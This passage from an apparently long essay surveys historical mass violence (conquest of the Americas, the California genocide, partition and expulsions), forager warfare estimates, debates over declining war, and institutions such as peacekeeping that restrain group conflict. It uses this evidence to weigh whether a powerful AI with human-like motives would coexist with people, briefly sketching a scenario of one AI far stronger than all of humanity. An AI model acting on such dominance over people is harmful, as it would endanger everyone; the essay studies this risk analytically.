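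The alliance brought Tlaxcala some self-government and relief from certain taxes, but its people became subjects of Spain. After they helped defeat the Aztecs, they had no comparable power to turn to if the Spaniards broke their promises.

The conquerors were frank about their motives. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who served under Cortés, wrote that his comrades had come to serve God and the king, and to get rich. They also had a legal justification. From 1513, before attacking indigenous people, Spanish commanders had to read them the *Requerimiento*, a statement that they owed obedience to the Spanish Crown. Winter notes in *Conquest* that it was in Spanish, which the listeners didn't understand, and that commanders often read it at night to sleeping villages. European law, like Māori custom, came to recognise conquest as a valid way to gain territory, so conquerors on both sides of the Pacific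 could believe they were following the rules.

The Spanish conquistadors could also be extremely violent. At Cajamarca, Pizarro's men captured the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush and killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants in an afternoon. Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but Pizarro had him executed anyway. The siege and sack of Tenochtitlan may have killed 100,000 people or more, many through hunger and disease.

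In the Americas after 1492, disease killed far more people than soldiers did. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) combined population estimates from across both continents. It estimates that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that the population had fallen by about 90 per cent by 1600, with some 55 million deaths. The 1492 figure is very uncertain, and the middle half of the study's estimates runs from 45 to 78 million. The study attributes most of the deaths to epidemics of smallpox, measles and other diseases to which people in the Americas had no immunity. War, famine and enslavement also caused deaths, but the study gives no separate figure for each cause.

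The Caribbean island of Hispaniola, which Spain colonised first, gives some idea of how far violence and forced labour could reduce a population without smallpox. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci estimates that 200,000 to 300,000 people lived there in 1492. A Spanish count in 1514 found about 26,000, four years before the first recorded smallpox epidemic. Livi-Bacci attributes much of the decline to gold mining, which took people away from their farms and families. Other infections may have arrived earlier and gone unrecorded, so the effects of violence and forced labour can't be fully separated from those of disease here either.

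In Mexico and Peru, disease, violence and forced labour often combined to kill people. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520, killing the new emperor and weakening the city before the siege. Afterwards, Spaniards forced villagers to work in mines and on estates, and moved many of them into crowded settlements where infections spread easily. If a hungry miner died of measles, both forced labour and disease had helped kill him. Even if violence and forced labour had caused only one in 20 deaths across the Americas (a hypothetical figure, not an estimate), they would have killed nearly 3 million people.

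The Spaniards wanted living subjects for their labor and tribute, and the epidemics left them with less of both. The death toll therefore suggests that a conquest can be catastrophic for the conquered even when the conquerors would prefer to keep them alive, and it is poor evidence that the Spaniards wanted to exterminate anyone.

### California from 1846

United States forces seized California from Mexico in 1846. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates in *An American Genocide* (2016) that California's Indian population fell from about 150,000 that year to about 30,000 by the early 1870s. These Indians belonged to many peoples and spoke dozens of languages. Some had worked for Mexican ranchers for years, and in 1848, the first year of the gold rush, Indians made up more than half of the miners. Settlers and Indians were therefore able to work together, though often on terms close to slavery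 for the Indians.

More than 200,000 newcomers arrived in the next few years. Many of them drove Indian miners away from the gold. Mining silt ruined the salmon rivers, and cattle ate the plants that Indians gathered for food. When hungry Indians killed cattle, settlers often attacked the nearest village without finding out who was responsible. In 1850, soldiers looking for the killers of two ranchers who had enslaved and starved local Indians massacred Pomo people on an island in Clear Lake. Many of those who died on the island had nothing to do with the ranchers' deaths. Estimates of the dead range from about 60 to several hundred.

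Madley searched newspapers, diaries and government records for individual killings. He found evidence that non-Indians killed between 9,492 and 16,094 California Indians from 1846 to 1873, and thinks the true number was higher. The recorded killings amount to between 8 and 13 per cent of the fall in population. Disease, hunger, forced labour and a low birth rate account for much of the rest. As in Mexico, these causes are hard to separate, because settlers drove people into the mountains, where they were more likely to starve or fall ill.

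California's state government paid for part of the killing. In 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" to continue until the Indians were extinct. Over the following years, the legislature authorised about $1.5 million in bonds for militia campaigns, and Congress later repaid much of the money. According to Madley, militias killed at least 1,342 Indians in 24 expeditions, while vigilantes killed more than 6,000. Madley argues that the militias did more harm than their own killings, because the state's money and approval encouraged the vigilantes. Settlers also had little to fear from the law if the only witnesses were Indians, because a court could not convict a white man on an Indian's testimony.

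Historians disagree about whether to call the whole process genocide. Madley does, citing officials who called for extermination, the money they spent, and the repeated massacres of men, women and children. Gary Clayton Anderson's *Ethnic Cleansing and the Indian* (2014) argues that "ethnic cleansing" is the better term because American policy was mainly to remove Indians from land that settlers wanted. A third view is that settlers committed genocide against particular peoples, such as the Yuki in the north, but the term doesn't fit every part of the state over 27 years.

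The difficulty in deciding whether this was genocide is intent, as it was for the International Court of Justice in the Bosnia case. Some militia leaders set out to kill every Indian in an area, while some federal officials tried, usually badly, to settle survivors on reservations and protect them. The case for calling it genocide is strongest for the campaigns of extermination and weaker for deaths from disease, unless officials knowingly kept people in conditions that would kill them. In 2019, Governor Gavin Newsom apologised on behalf of California and called what had happened genocide.

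In California, state policy is hard to separate from private motives because the state was a democracy for its white men. Many of these voters wanted the land, and the politicians they elected paid for militias to clear it of Native people.

### Three mass displacements

In the Chathams, the Americas and California, newcomers took over land that others had occupied for centuries. The largest displacements of the twentieth century, by contrast, often separated people who had lived side by side for generations.

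Greece and Turkey agreed to a population exchange at Lausanne in January 1923, after a war in which both armies had burned villages and killed civilians. The convention forced Orthodox Christians in Turkey to move to Greece and Muslims in Greece to move to Turkey, with exceptions for Istanbul and Western Thrace. It sorted people by religion rather than by language, so Turkish-speaking Christians and Greek-speaking Muslims had to move to countries where they didn't speak their neighbours' language.

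No such agreement preceded the partition of British India in August 1947. Leaders of both India and Pakistan expected religious minorities to stay where they were. The British lawyer Cyril Radcliffe drew the border in about five weeks, and officials published it only two days after independence. The worst violence was in Punjab, where Muslims, Sikhs and Hindus spoke the same language and often lived in the same villages. Armed bands on both sides attacked villages, refugee columns and trains. People fled because they feared massacre, and the stories they told where they arrived led others to take revenge on minorities there.

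Much of this violence took planning. In *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?*, Saumitra Jha and Steven Wilkinson (2012) compared districts whose soldiers had, largely by chance, seen different amounts of fighting in the Second World War. Minorities were more likely to be gone after the partition of India in districts whose soldiers had more months of combat. Fear and hatred were widespread, but knowing how to organise an attack apparently mattered too.

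After 1944, Germans fled or were expelled from Poland, Czechoslovakia and other parts of eastern Europe. Nazi Germany had murdered millions of people in the region, and had used the German minority in Czechoslovakia as an excuse to break up the country. Many Poles and Czechs wanted revenge, and their governments also thought removing the Germans would prevent another war. In August 1945 the Allies agreed at Potsdam that any transfers should be "orderly and humane". By then soldiers and militias had marched hundreds of thousands of people to the border, and others had died in internment camps.

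| Displacement | How it came about | People displaced | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece and Turkey, 1922–24 | Flight during the war, then a treaty | About 1.2 million Christians and 350,000 to 400,000 Muslims | No reliable total; many died in the war or of disease as refugees |
| India and Pakistan, from 1947 | Mostly unplanned flight from violence | About 12 to 15 million | 200,000 to 2 million |
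| Germans in eastern Europe, 1944–50 | Flight, local expulsions, then transfers approved by the Allies | About 12 to 14 million | 500,000 to 2 million |

Most of the Christians had fled Turkey before the convention existed, and only about 200,000 moved under it, so it mostly made an earlier flight permanent. The table is therefore weak evidence that a treaty made displacement less deadly. A fairer comparison is within the German case, where fewer people generally died in the later, supervised transfers than in the flight and expulsions of 1945. Supervision seems to have helped, but the people transferred still had no choice about leaving.

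The range for Germans is wide partly because the older estimates of about 2 million counted everyone statisticians could not account for. Historians who count only documented deaths favour figures nearer 500,000. The estimates for partition are also uncertain, because nobody kept reliable records during the violence.

### What else could explain the outcomes?

Complete extermination was rare in these cases, though some small Californian peoples did not survive as communities. Ishi, who came out of the hills in 1911, was the last known member of the Yahi. Moriori survived enslavement, and many of their descendants also have Māori ancestors. In Mexico and Peru, millions of people still speak indigenous languages, and millions more have both Spanish and indigenous ancestors. West Germany absorbed most of the Germans it received, but its people already regarded them as German.

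| Case | What happened to the weaker side | Causes other than motives |
|---|---|---|
| Chatham Islands | Massacre, then enslavement | Muskets, a European ship, later disease |
| Mexico and Peru | Conquest, forced labour, partial absorption | Epidemics, indigenous allies, steel and horses, royal policy |
| California | Killing, expulsion, forced labour | Disease, hunger, a gold rush, state and federal money |
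| Greece and Turkey | Expulsion in both directions | A lost war, then a treaty |
| India and Pakistan | Expulsion and massacre in both directions | A sudden border, a collapse of policing, trained soldiers |
| Germans in eastern Europe | Expulsion | Nazi occupation, Allied policy |

Disease explains many of the deaths, but it explains few of the decisions to attack. Smallpox helped Cortés take Tenochtitlan, but it wasn't why he wanted the city. Technology explains which groups were able to attack. Moriori had no ships that could reach Taranaki, so nobody can know how well Nunuku's law would have held if they had been the stronger side and short of land.

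State policy, by contrast, is one of the ways people act on their motives together. A militia campaign in California needed legislators who wanted votes, and volunteers who wanted pay, land or revenge. The state's role therefore doesn't mean human motives weren't to blame. But state policy does help explain why people with much the same motives killed their neighbours in one year and traded with them in another.

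A defender of human-like AI could object that all these cases come from the worst episodes in history. They do, so we can't use them to estimate how often a stronger group attacks a weaker one.

The selection distorts comparisons within a case less. Ngāti Mutunga treated Moriori far worse than they treated Ngāti Tama, and Indian districts with similar populations had different amounts of violence. Such comparisons can suggest what makes violence worse once a conflict has begun, but they are less useful for explaining why most groups, most of the time, leave their neighbours alone. Moriori apparently did so for about 500 years, and hardly anyone would have heard of Nunuku's law if the *Lord Rodney* had not brought the invaders.

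## How common is mass violence compared with peace?

Even a long and accurate list of atrocities includes only the times groups attacked each other, not the times they could have done so and didn't. Historians know about the siege of Tenochtitlan because people on both sides described it, but two villages that traded fish for salt for 300 years without fighting may leave no sign that they ever met. Records can also undercount violence, because a group that wipes out a small neighbour may leave nobody to report it. Moriori elders could list their dead in 1862 only because some Moriori had survived.

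To estimate how likely violence is, a researcher would have to count every pair of groups in contact, including those that never fought. The researcher would also need to know how long each contact lasted, how strong the two sides were, and whether either attacked. If 10 mass attacks broke out among 200 pairs of neighbouring groups over 50 years, the rate would be 10 in 10,000 pair-years, or 0.1 per cent per pair per year. Fearon and David Laitin attempted such a count for ethnic groups in Africa and found that very few potential conflicts became violent.

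How common war between states appears depends heavily on which pairs of states are counted. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which tracks armed conflicts, recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so if each conflict involved one pair, about one pair in 2,300 was fighting. But most pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, have little to fight over. Only about 300 pairs share a land border, and eight conflicts is about one for every 40 of those, though not all eight were between neighbours. Iran and Israel, for example, have no common border.

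Comparing periods is harder still, because the number of pairs of states grows roughly with the square of the number of states, as Clauset (2019) points out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and 200 states form 19,900. If empires broke up so that 50 states became 200, and the number of wars stayed the same, the rate of war per pair would fall by 94 per cent.

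An average also hides the effect of unequal power. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 in every 100 pairs are evenly matched and have a 0.1 per cent chance of a mass attack each year, while the other five are very unequal and have a 2 per cent chance. The average is about 0.2 per cent, only a tenth of the risk in the unequal pairs. Unequal pairs might even fight less, because a group that can't resist may give in, but that isn't peaceful coexistence. Moriori remained slaves for about 20 years after the widespread killing stopped, and counting only attacks would class those years as peaceful.

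### Foragers and prehistory

For most of our species' existence, people lived by hunting and gathering, without states, courts or police. If their groups nearly always lived in peace, human motives might be enough to keep the peace with little help from institutions. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) estimated how many of these people died in war, to test whether war was deadly enough to spread altruism in the way Choi and Bowles's simulation suggested.

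Bowles collected 15 estimates from excavated skeletons and eight from studies of recent foragers. On average, war caused 14 per cent of deaths. The estimates ranged from none at Gobero in Niger to 46 per cent at a burial site in Nubia, although a nearby site of about the same age had only 3 per cent. Bowles counted ambushes and revenge murders as war if several members of one group attacked someone from another.

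Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, concluded that foragers were much more peaceful. To avoid picking cases that suited them, they took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard anthropological sample. They then examined all 148 deadly attacks recorded in the earliest good descriptions of each society. Where the killers and victims were clear, 55 per cent of the attacks had one killer and one victim. Men fought over women, avenged relatives or quarrelled about stolen honey.

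About a third of the 148 attacks, 50 in all, arose from disputes between groups. But the Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for 38 of those 50, and without the Tiwi the share falls to 15 per cent. Three societies had no recorded killings. Fry and Söderberg think mobile foragers have little reason or ability to make war. Their bands are small, and many people have relatives in neighbouring bands. Nobody can order anyone else to fight, there is little to steal, and people who quarrel can walk away.

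The two studies disagree partly because Bowles measured the share of all deaths that were due to war, while Fry and Söderberg measured the share of deadly attacks that were between groups. The Tiwi are by far the most violent people in Fry and Söderberg's sample but are below average in Bowles's, with 10 per cent of deaths due to war.

That doesn't explain the whole disagreement. If 15 per cent of killings were between groups, war could cause 14 per cent of all deaths only if more than nine in ten people died by violence. Attacks between groups may each have killed more people, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference. The studies must also cover different societies or use different definitions of war.

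Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, disagrees with Fry and Söderberg about which societies to include and what counts as war. They left out foragers who settled in places with plenty of food, some of whom fought a great deal. At 30 sites in British Columbia, war caused an estimated 23 per cent of deaths. All 21 societies they included lived under at least the formal authority of a state, which probably reduced fighting. They also classed revenge against a particular killer as personal, whereas Bowles counts it as war if several people from one group carried it out against another group.

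Fry and Söderberg objected in turn that some of the deaths in Bowles's data were murders of indigenous people by ranchers and settlers. Two of the 23 estimates do include such murders, but removing those two estimates lowers the average only to 13 per cent.

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), Gómez, Verdú and colleagues used far more data but asked a broader question. They estimated the share of deaths in 1,024 mammal species caused by members of the same species, which averaged 0.3 per cent. Closely related species tend to have similar rates, so the researchers used our place in the mammal family tree to predict a rate of 2 per cent for humans. This is above the average because primates are unusually violent and because social, territorial species kill more of their own. The prediction is only a rough guide, since chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives with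 very different rates.

They then compared the prediction with records from more than 600 human populations. The rate in prehistoric bands and tribes was close to 2 per cent. It was higher in most later periods but fell markedly in modern times, and it was below the prediction in societies with states.

| | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowles | Deaths in war as a share of all deaths | 14 per cent on average |
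| Fry and Söderberg | Attacks between groups as a share of all deadly attacks | 34 per cent, or 15 per cent without the Tiwi |
| Gómez and colleagues | Killings of every kind as a share of all deaths | About 2 per cent in prehistoric bands and tribes |

The last figure includes murder, infanticide and execution, yet it is only a seventh of Bowles's figure for war alone. Gómez and colleagues think this is probably because they included more populations and gave more weight to larger samples. Weighting can change the result greatly. If 9 of 20 skeletons at one site show fatal wounds, and 10 of 980 do at another, the average of the two sites' rates is 23 per cent, but fewer than 2 per cent of all the skeletons show such wounds.

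Bowles's average is probably too high for foragers in general, since archaeologists who find a massacre have more reason to count wounds than those who find an ordinary cemetery. Many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, though, which lowers the count. Even on Bowles's estimate, six in seven people died of something other than war. None of these studies shows how often neighbouring groups fought, because frequent raids with few casualties can produce the same share of deaths as a long peace broken by one massacre. The clearest result is that the rates vary widely among people with the same evolved motives.

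### Has violence declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over thousands of years, and credited much of the decline to states and to the growth of reason and empathy. *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* notes that Pinker admitted we can't know which century was the worst, because even twentieth-century death tolls are uncertain.

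Much of Pinker's case depends on dividing deaths by population. If the population doubles and wars kill as many people as before, each person's risk halves. This is the right calculation for someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war, but it is less suitable for judging whether groups have become more peaceful. Clauset objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population grew. According to *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, other critics question how Pinker grouped deaths spread over very different areas and lengths of time. A century-long conquest, for example, is hard to compare with a six-year war.

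Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about risk, raised a different objection. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so a peaceful period may mean only that no enormous war has happened yet. Suppose 99 per cent of wars kill 10,000 people and 1 per cent kill 10 million. The true average is about 110,000 deaths per war. But 50 wars in a row have a 61 per cent chance of including none of the larger ones, and anyone who studied only those 50 would put the average at 10,000.

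*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) found no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the past 500 years. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) estimates that the true average death toll of a conflict is about three times the average for recorded conflicts. It also finds that the time since the last major conflict does not help predict when the next will start.

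Clauset tested whether the period since the Second World War, which historians often call the "long peace", is unusual enough to need an explanation. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Their sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, *α* is about 1.53. Once such a war reaches a given size, the chance that it will grow to at least ten times that size is therefore 10<sup>−0.53</sup>, or about 30 per cent.

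Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars occurred every 6.2 years on average before 1940, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated many alternative histories, keeping each war's starting year but drawing its size at random from those of the 95 real wars. In 62 per cent of the simulations, a stretch of peace occurred that was at least as long and as quiet as the real one. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any century.

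On these figures, first published in 2018, the long peace would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 to count as a real change by the usual statistical standard. With no more large wars, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, but the war between Russia and Ukraine is already well over the threshold. In *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, published in Nautilus, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model that included who fought, where and why might show a change sooner.

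The risk of large wars may still have fallen, as Clauset accepts, though he thinks a dramatic fall would have shown up. The rate of large wars fell by half, but such wars are too rare for the test to show whether this was luck. The data also leave out civil wars and massacres by governments, so they can't show whether genocide has become rarer. Choosing 1945 as the starting point is another problem, because almost any period would look calm if it began just after the deadliest war on record. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, likens belief in the long peace to the mistake of a marksman who shoots at a wall and then draws the target around the holes.

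Pinker may be right that people have become less violent, but the record of wars is too short to prove it. Someone who hopes human-like motives are becoming safer as civilisation advances can't yet rely on that trend.

### The latest figures

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University. Since the Rwandan genocide in 1994, only one year has been deadlier. The UCDP counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records begin in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, the annual overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same data and gives a similar total. It divides the deaths into three kinds:

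- about 153,000 in fighting that involved a state, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine;
- about 14,500 in fighting between other armed groups, such as drug cartels;
- about 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024.

Most of the increase in attacks on civilians occurred in Sudan, where a paramilitary alliance massacred people after capturing the city of El Fasher. Rustad adds that the past five years had more battle deaths than the previous 20 combined.

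Even so, 244,600 deaths is about three per 100,000 people worldwide. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so organised violence directly caused about 0.4 per cent of deaths. That share is well below all the averages for prehistory. The comparison is rough, though, because the modern figure leaves out ordinary murders and deaths from wartime hunger and disease.

Some of these deaths are central to disputes about genocide. In September 2025 a commission of inquiry appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The International Court of Justice had ordered Israel in January 2024 to take steps to prevent genocidal acts there, without deciding whether genocide had taken place. In January 2025 the United States government determined that the Rapid Support Forces, the main force in the alliance that later took El Fasher, had committed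 genocide in Sudan. The findings by the commission and the US government are not court judgments.

Displacement affects far more people than killing does. *Figures at a glance*, from the UN's refugee agency (UNHCR), reports that 118.2 million people, or one person in 70 worldwide, were living away from home because of persecution, conflict or violence at the end of June 2026. Nearly 60 per cent of them were still in their own countries. The total includes people who fled years ago, so it doesn't measure how many had to leave in a single year. It also combines people who fled fighting in general with those whom an enemy deliberately drove out.

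The number of displaced people fell in 2025 for the first time in a decade, from 123.2 million to 117.8 million, according to UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026). This was partly because 14.7 million people went home. But UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports that most returned to dangerous places or under pressure. Many Afghans, for example, went back because the countries sheltering them had changed their policies.

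### When a low rate is not low enough

Most groups live in peace with most of their neighbours in most years, and wars and massacres are exceptions even in a year as bad as 2025. This is some evidence that beings with human motives can coexist, but it doesn't show how much of the peace is due to those motives and how much to fear, distance or law.

A peaceful record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of an attack were about 0.6 per cent a year, there would still be a one in 20 chance of 500 peaceful years. Ten peaceful years would be just as likely if the yearly chance were 26 per cent, so a decade in which a powerful AI lived peacefully with people would rule out only very large risks. Both calculations assume that conditions stay the same. For the Moriori, conditions changed when people with muskets arrived, and centuries of peace were no guide to what happened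 next.

How much a low rate of mass violence matters also depends on whether people can recover. Imagine two worlds that each lose an average of one person in 10,000 to mass violence every year. In the first, the deaths come steadily, and each generation replaces its losses. In the second, mass violence kills nobody in most years, but every year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills everyone. After 1,000 years, the first world is still populated, while there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that everyone in the second is dead.

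Human history has involved many groups, so violence between any two has always left others outside it. Settlers destroyed the Yahi as a people, but other groups lived on, and France and Germany became allies within a few decades of the Second World War. If a single AI became far stronger than all of humanity, the only pair would be the AI and humanity, with no people outside it.

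## Which institutions have restrained violence between groups?

Neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa seldom fought in the decades after independence, though they had many reasons to. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) compares the recorded outbreaks of communal violence between 1960 and 1979 with the number of neighbouring pairs that could have fought. About 5 pairs in every 10,000 fought in an average year, which gives a pair about a 2.5 per cent chance of violence over 50 years. Even if the records missed nine outbreaks in ten, 995 pairs in every 1,000 would have had no outbreak in an average year.

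People in those groups still cheated, robbed and insulted one another, and Fearon and Laitin asked why these quarrels so rarely grew into larger conflicts. They credited institutions, meaning lasting rules with some means of enforcing them. An institution can be as formal as a court or as informal as a shared understanding about who deals with a thief.

### Groups that punish their own offenders

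In Fearon and Laitin's model, people from two groups meet repeatedly, and anyone can gain by cheating in a single meeting. People know how members of their own group have behaved, but can't tell members of the other group apart. Soon nobody will deal with a person who cheats their own group, but that person could cheat outsiders for years.

When someone cheats a member of another group, the victim's group can retaliate against everyone in the cheat's group. Fearon and Laitin call this a spiral, and fear of it may keep most people honest. The victim's group can instead leave the cheat's own group to find and punish him, which is called in-group policing. His neighbours can punish the right person because they know who he is.

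Both arrangements work as long as nobody cheats or appears to cheat. As an invented example, suppose two groups have 1,000 dealings a month, and one in 1,000 ends in cheating or in a misunderstanding that looks like cheating. If every offence set off a spiral, only 37 per cent of months would pass without one. With in-group policing, the same offences would lead to about one punishment a month, and everyone else would carry on trading.

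The fear that a quarrel will spiral into wider violence can give a group a reason to punish its own members for wronging outsiders. The Ottoman Empire made this policing an official duty of Christian and Jewish leaders, who ran their own courts and answered to the sultan for how their communities behaved. Fearon and Laitin rely on their model and on historical examples to argue that such policing kept most quarrels small, because their count of African conflicts doesn't prove it.

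A group can use in-group policing to punish moderates as well as thieves. Schissler notes that Laitin and the sociologist Rogers Brubaker later named in-group policing as one of the processes that foster ethnic violence. Their examples include insurgents who murdered dissidents and suspected traitors on their own side. Bhavnani and Backer compare Fearon and Laitin's model with one of their own, in which sanctions within a group accompany extreme violence. In Rwanda, bands policed their own group very effectively by punishing Hutus who refused to join the genocide.

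### Clubs, unions and trade associations

India is a good place to test what else might keep the peace, because Hindus and Muslims live side by side all over the country but riot in only a few places. *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society* (Varshney, 2001) draws on newspaper reports of every known Hindu–Muslim riot from 1950 to 1995, which together killed 7,173 people. Nearly 46 per cent of the deaths occurred in eight cities that held about 5 per cent of India's population. Less than 4 per cent occurred in villages, where most Indians lived.

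Varshney then paired three violent cities with three peaceful ones that had similar proportions of Muslims. Aligarh in the north and Calicut in the south were both 36 to 38 per cent Muslim. Aligarh was one of the eight worst cities for riots, while Calicut had no riots in the twentieth century. Between 1989 and 1992, Hindu nationalists campaigned to destroy a mosque at Ayodhya, and rumours spread in both cities. People in Calicut heard that someone had thrown pigs into mosques and that Muslims had attacked a famous temple. Committees of Hindus and Muslims checked the stories, local newspapers denied them, and nobody rioted.

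In Aligarh, two of the largest Hindi newspapers reported that Muslim staff at the university hospital were murdering Hindu patients. Nobody had been murdered there, but gangs went out to take revenge, and nearly 70 people died. Aligarh had neighbourhood committees too, but each usually had members of only one religion. Their members sat up at night collecting weapons and hearing rumours they couldn't check, which made them more afraid.

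Varshney's explanation is that people in Calicut already knew one another. About 90 per cent of the families surveyed there said their children played with children of the other religion, compared with 42 per cent in Aligarh. Varshney thinks formal associations mattered more than these everyday contacts. In 11 of Calicut's 26 registered trade associations, members of different religions shared the top posts. Even the porters, about 60 per cent of them Hindu and 40 per cent Muslim, had unions. Aligarh's traders split in the 1980s, and one half joined the BJP, the Hindu nationalist party.

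One argument for associations is that the people of a city can't all know each other. Connecting each of *N* people with every other takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 links, which is just under 500,000 in a village of 1,000 people but about 245 billion in a city of 700,000, the size of Calicut. The head of a traders' association, however, can speak for hundreds of people and telephone someone who speaks for hundreds more.

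Associations also changed what politicians could gain from violence. The BJP's leader in Calicut admitted to Varshney that dividing Hindus from Muslims would win votes for the party. He held back because voters might blame the BJP for ending the peace.

The causation could run the other way, since riots break up friendships and mixed clubs. This probably explains part of the pattern, because older people in Aligarh remembered more mixed neighbourhoods in the 1930s and 1940s, which people left as politicians began to use thugs. Varshney's best reply is Surat, which had been peaceful for nearly 70 years before the mosque fell in December 1992. Riots then killed 192 people in the city's shantytowns. Nobody died in the old city, where Hindu and Muslim businessmen belonged to the same associations and quickly set up joint watches. But the shantytowns were also full of recent migrants who worked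 very long hours, so associations were not the only difference. John Darby's study of three mixed districts of Belfast fits Varshney's findings. The quiet district had mixed football, bowling and single parents' clubs, although its churches and schools were as segregated as those in the other two.

Varshney expected associations to restrain riots but not necessarily killing that a state encourages. In 2002 mobs in Gujarat, the state where Surat is, killed more than 1,000 people, most of them Muslims. Dhattiwala and Michael Biggs (2012) found that killings were most likely where the BJP, which governed the state, faced the closest electoral contests. At the next election the party's vote rose most in the districts with the worst violence, and police chiefs from those districts were more likely to be promoted. Voters in Gujarat seem to have rewarded the party for the violence, whereas the politician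 in Calicut had feared that voters would punish his party for it.

### Peacekeepers

Once a war has begun, the two sides may need outsiders to keep them apart. United Nations peacekeepers patrol between the armies, report breaches of a ceasefire and make a surprise attack harder, but they seldom try to defeat anyone. Their work eases the commitment problem because each side has less to fear if the other breaks its word.

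In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied 36 African conflicts month by month from 1991 to 2008, 12 of which had UN missions. They counted the personnel deployed, whereas earlier researchers, Shannon explains, had often treated all missions alike, although some had 30,000 armed personnel and others only a few unarmed observers. They found that fighters killed far fewer civilians where the UN had several thousand troops and several hundred police.

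Battle deaths were also lower where UN troops were present. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon report in *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars* that fighting between a government and a rebel group caused almost 22 deaths a month on average without UN troops, and about six with 10,000 troops present. If the troops stayed for all 72 months of an average conflict, there would be roughly 1,150 fewer deaths for each pair of government and rebel group.

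Some findings about UN peacekeeping are odd. Blocq (2014) points out in *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War* that each UN police officer appeared to be more than ten times as effective as a soldier at protecting civilians, and nobody had shown how the police did this. The presence of unarmed observers was associated with more killing of civilians. Observers may provoke violence, or the UN may send them to places that are already getting worse.

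The UN doesn't choose its peacekeeping missions at random, which can distort a simple comparison of wars with and without peacekeepers. Peacekeepers will look less useful than they are if the UN sends them where war is hardest to stop, and more useful if it sends them where both sides are tired of fighting. The political scientist Page Fortna first worked out where peacekeepers tend to go after civil wars, then allowed for the conditions that affect both where they go and whether peace lasts. Peace still lasted longer with peacekeepers present. In a later book, Fortna estimated that they cut the risk of another war by more than half.

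Such adjustments work only for conditions that someone has measured. Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, therefore looked for something that changes the number of peacekeepers but doesn't depend on how a war is going. African states take turns on the UN Security Council, and those with more power there get more peacekeepers sent to the wars they care about. The rotation follows its own timetable, so it works somewhat like a lottery. The study found that the additional peacekeepers protected civilians, which is the best causal evidence so far. This evidence would mislead only if council members also affected the killing in other ways, such as by bringing in aid or putting pressure on a neighbour.

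Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that scholars could stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why. However, in 2014 Matthew Kocher had published a critical re-analysis of the study of civilian deaths, to which Hultman and colleagues published a reply. Lise Howard also concedes in an article in The Conversation that missions often increase human trafficking and transactional sex.

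The worst failures came when peacekeepers lacked the permission or the strength to fight. On 8 April 1994, 90 Belgian peacekeepers raised the UN flag over a school in Rwanda's capital, Kigali, to mark it as a safe haven for Tutsis. According to *The Evolution of Local-Level UN Peacekeeping*, they left three days later because they had no authority to use force to protect civilians. About 2,000 people were sheltering there, and militias killed most of them within hours. Ten days later the Security Council cut the UN mission in Rwanda from about 2,500 troops to 270.

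The Council had declared Srebrenica, in Bosnia, a "safe area", and its resolution, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes, did allow peacekeepers to answer attacks with force. But the Council approved only 7,600 of the 34,000 troops UN commanders had requested to protect Bosnia's safe areas. When Bosnian Serb forces attacked in July 1995, they took Dutch peacekeepers hostage and killed more than 8,000 Bosniaks, as *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* recounts. In both places, people had gathered because they expected the UN to protect them, which made them easier to find.

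Campbell and Cunningham report that the number of uniformed UN peacekeepers fell from 100,376 in 2016 to 52,486 in 2025. They explain that divisions among the Security Council's permanent members have stopped the Council from creating new missions. If peacekeeping saves lives, as research suggests, this decline will have led to more deaths.

### The ban on conquest

Under international law, conquerors once gained title to whatever they took. That changed when most of the world's governments renounced war in the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact and the 1945 UN Charter banned force against any state's territory.

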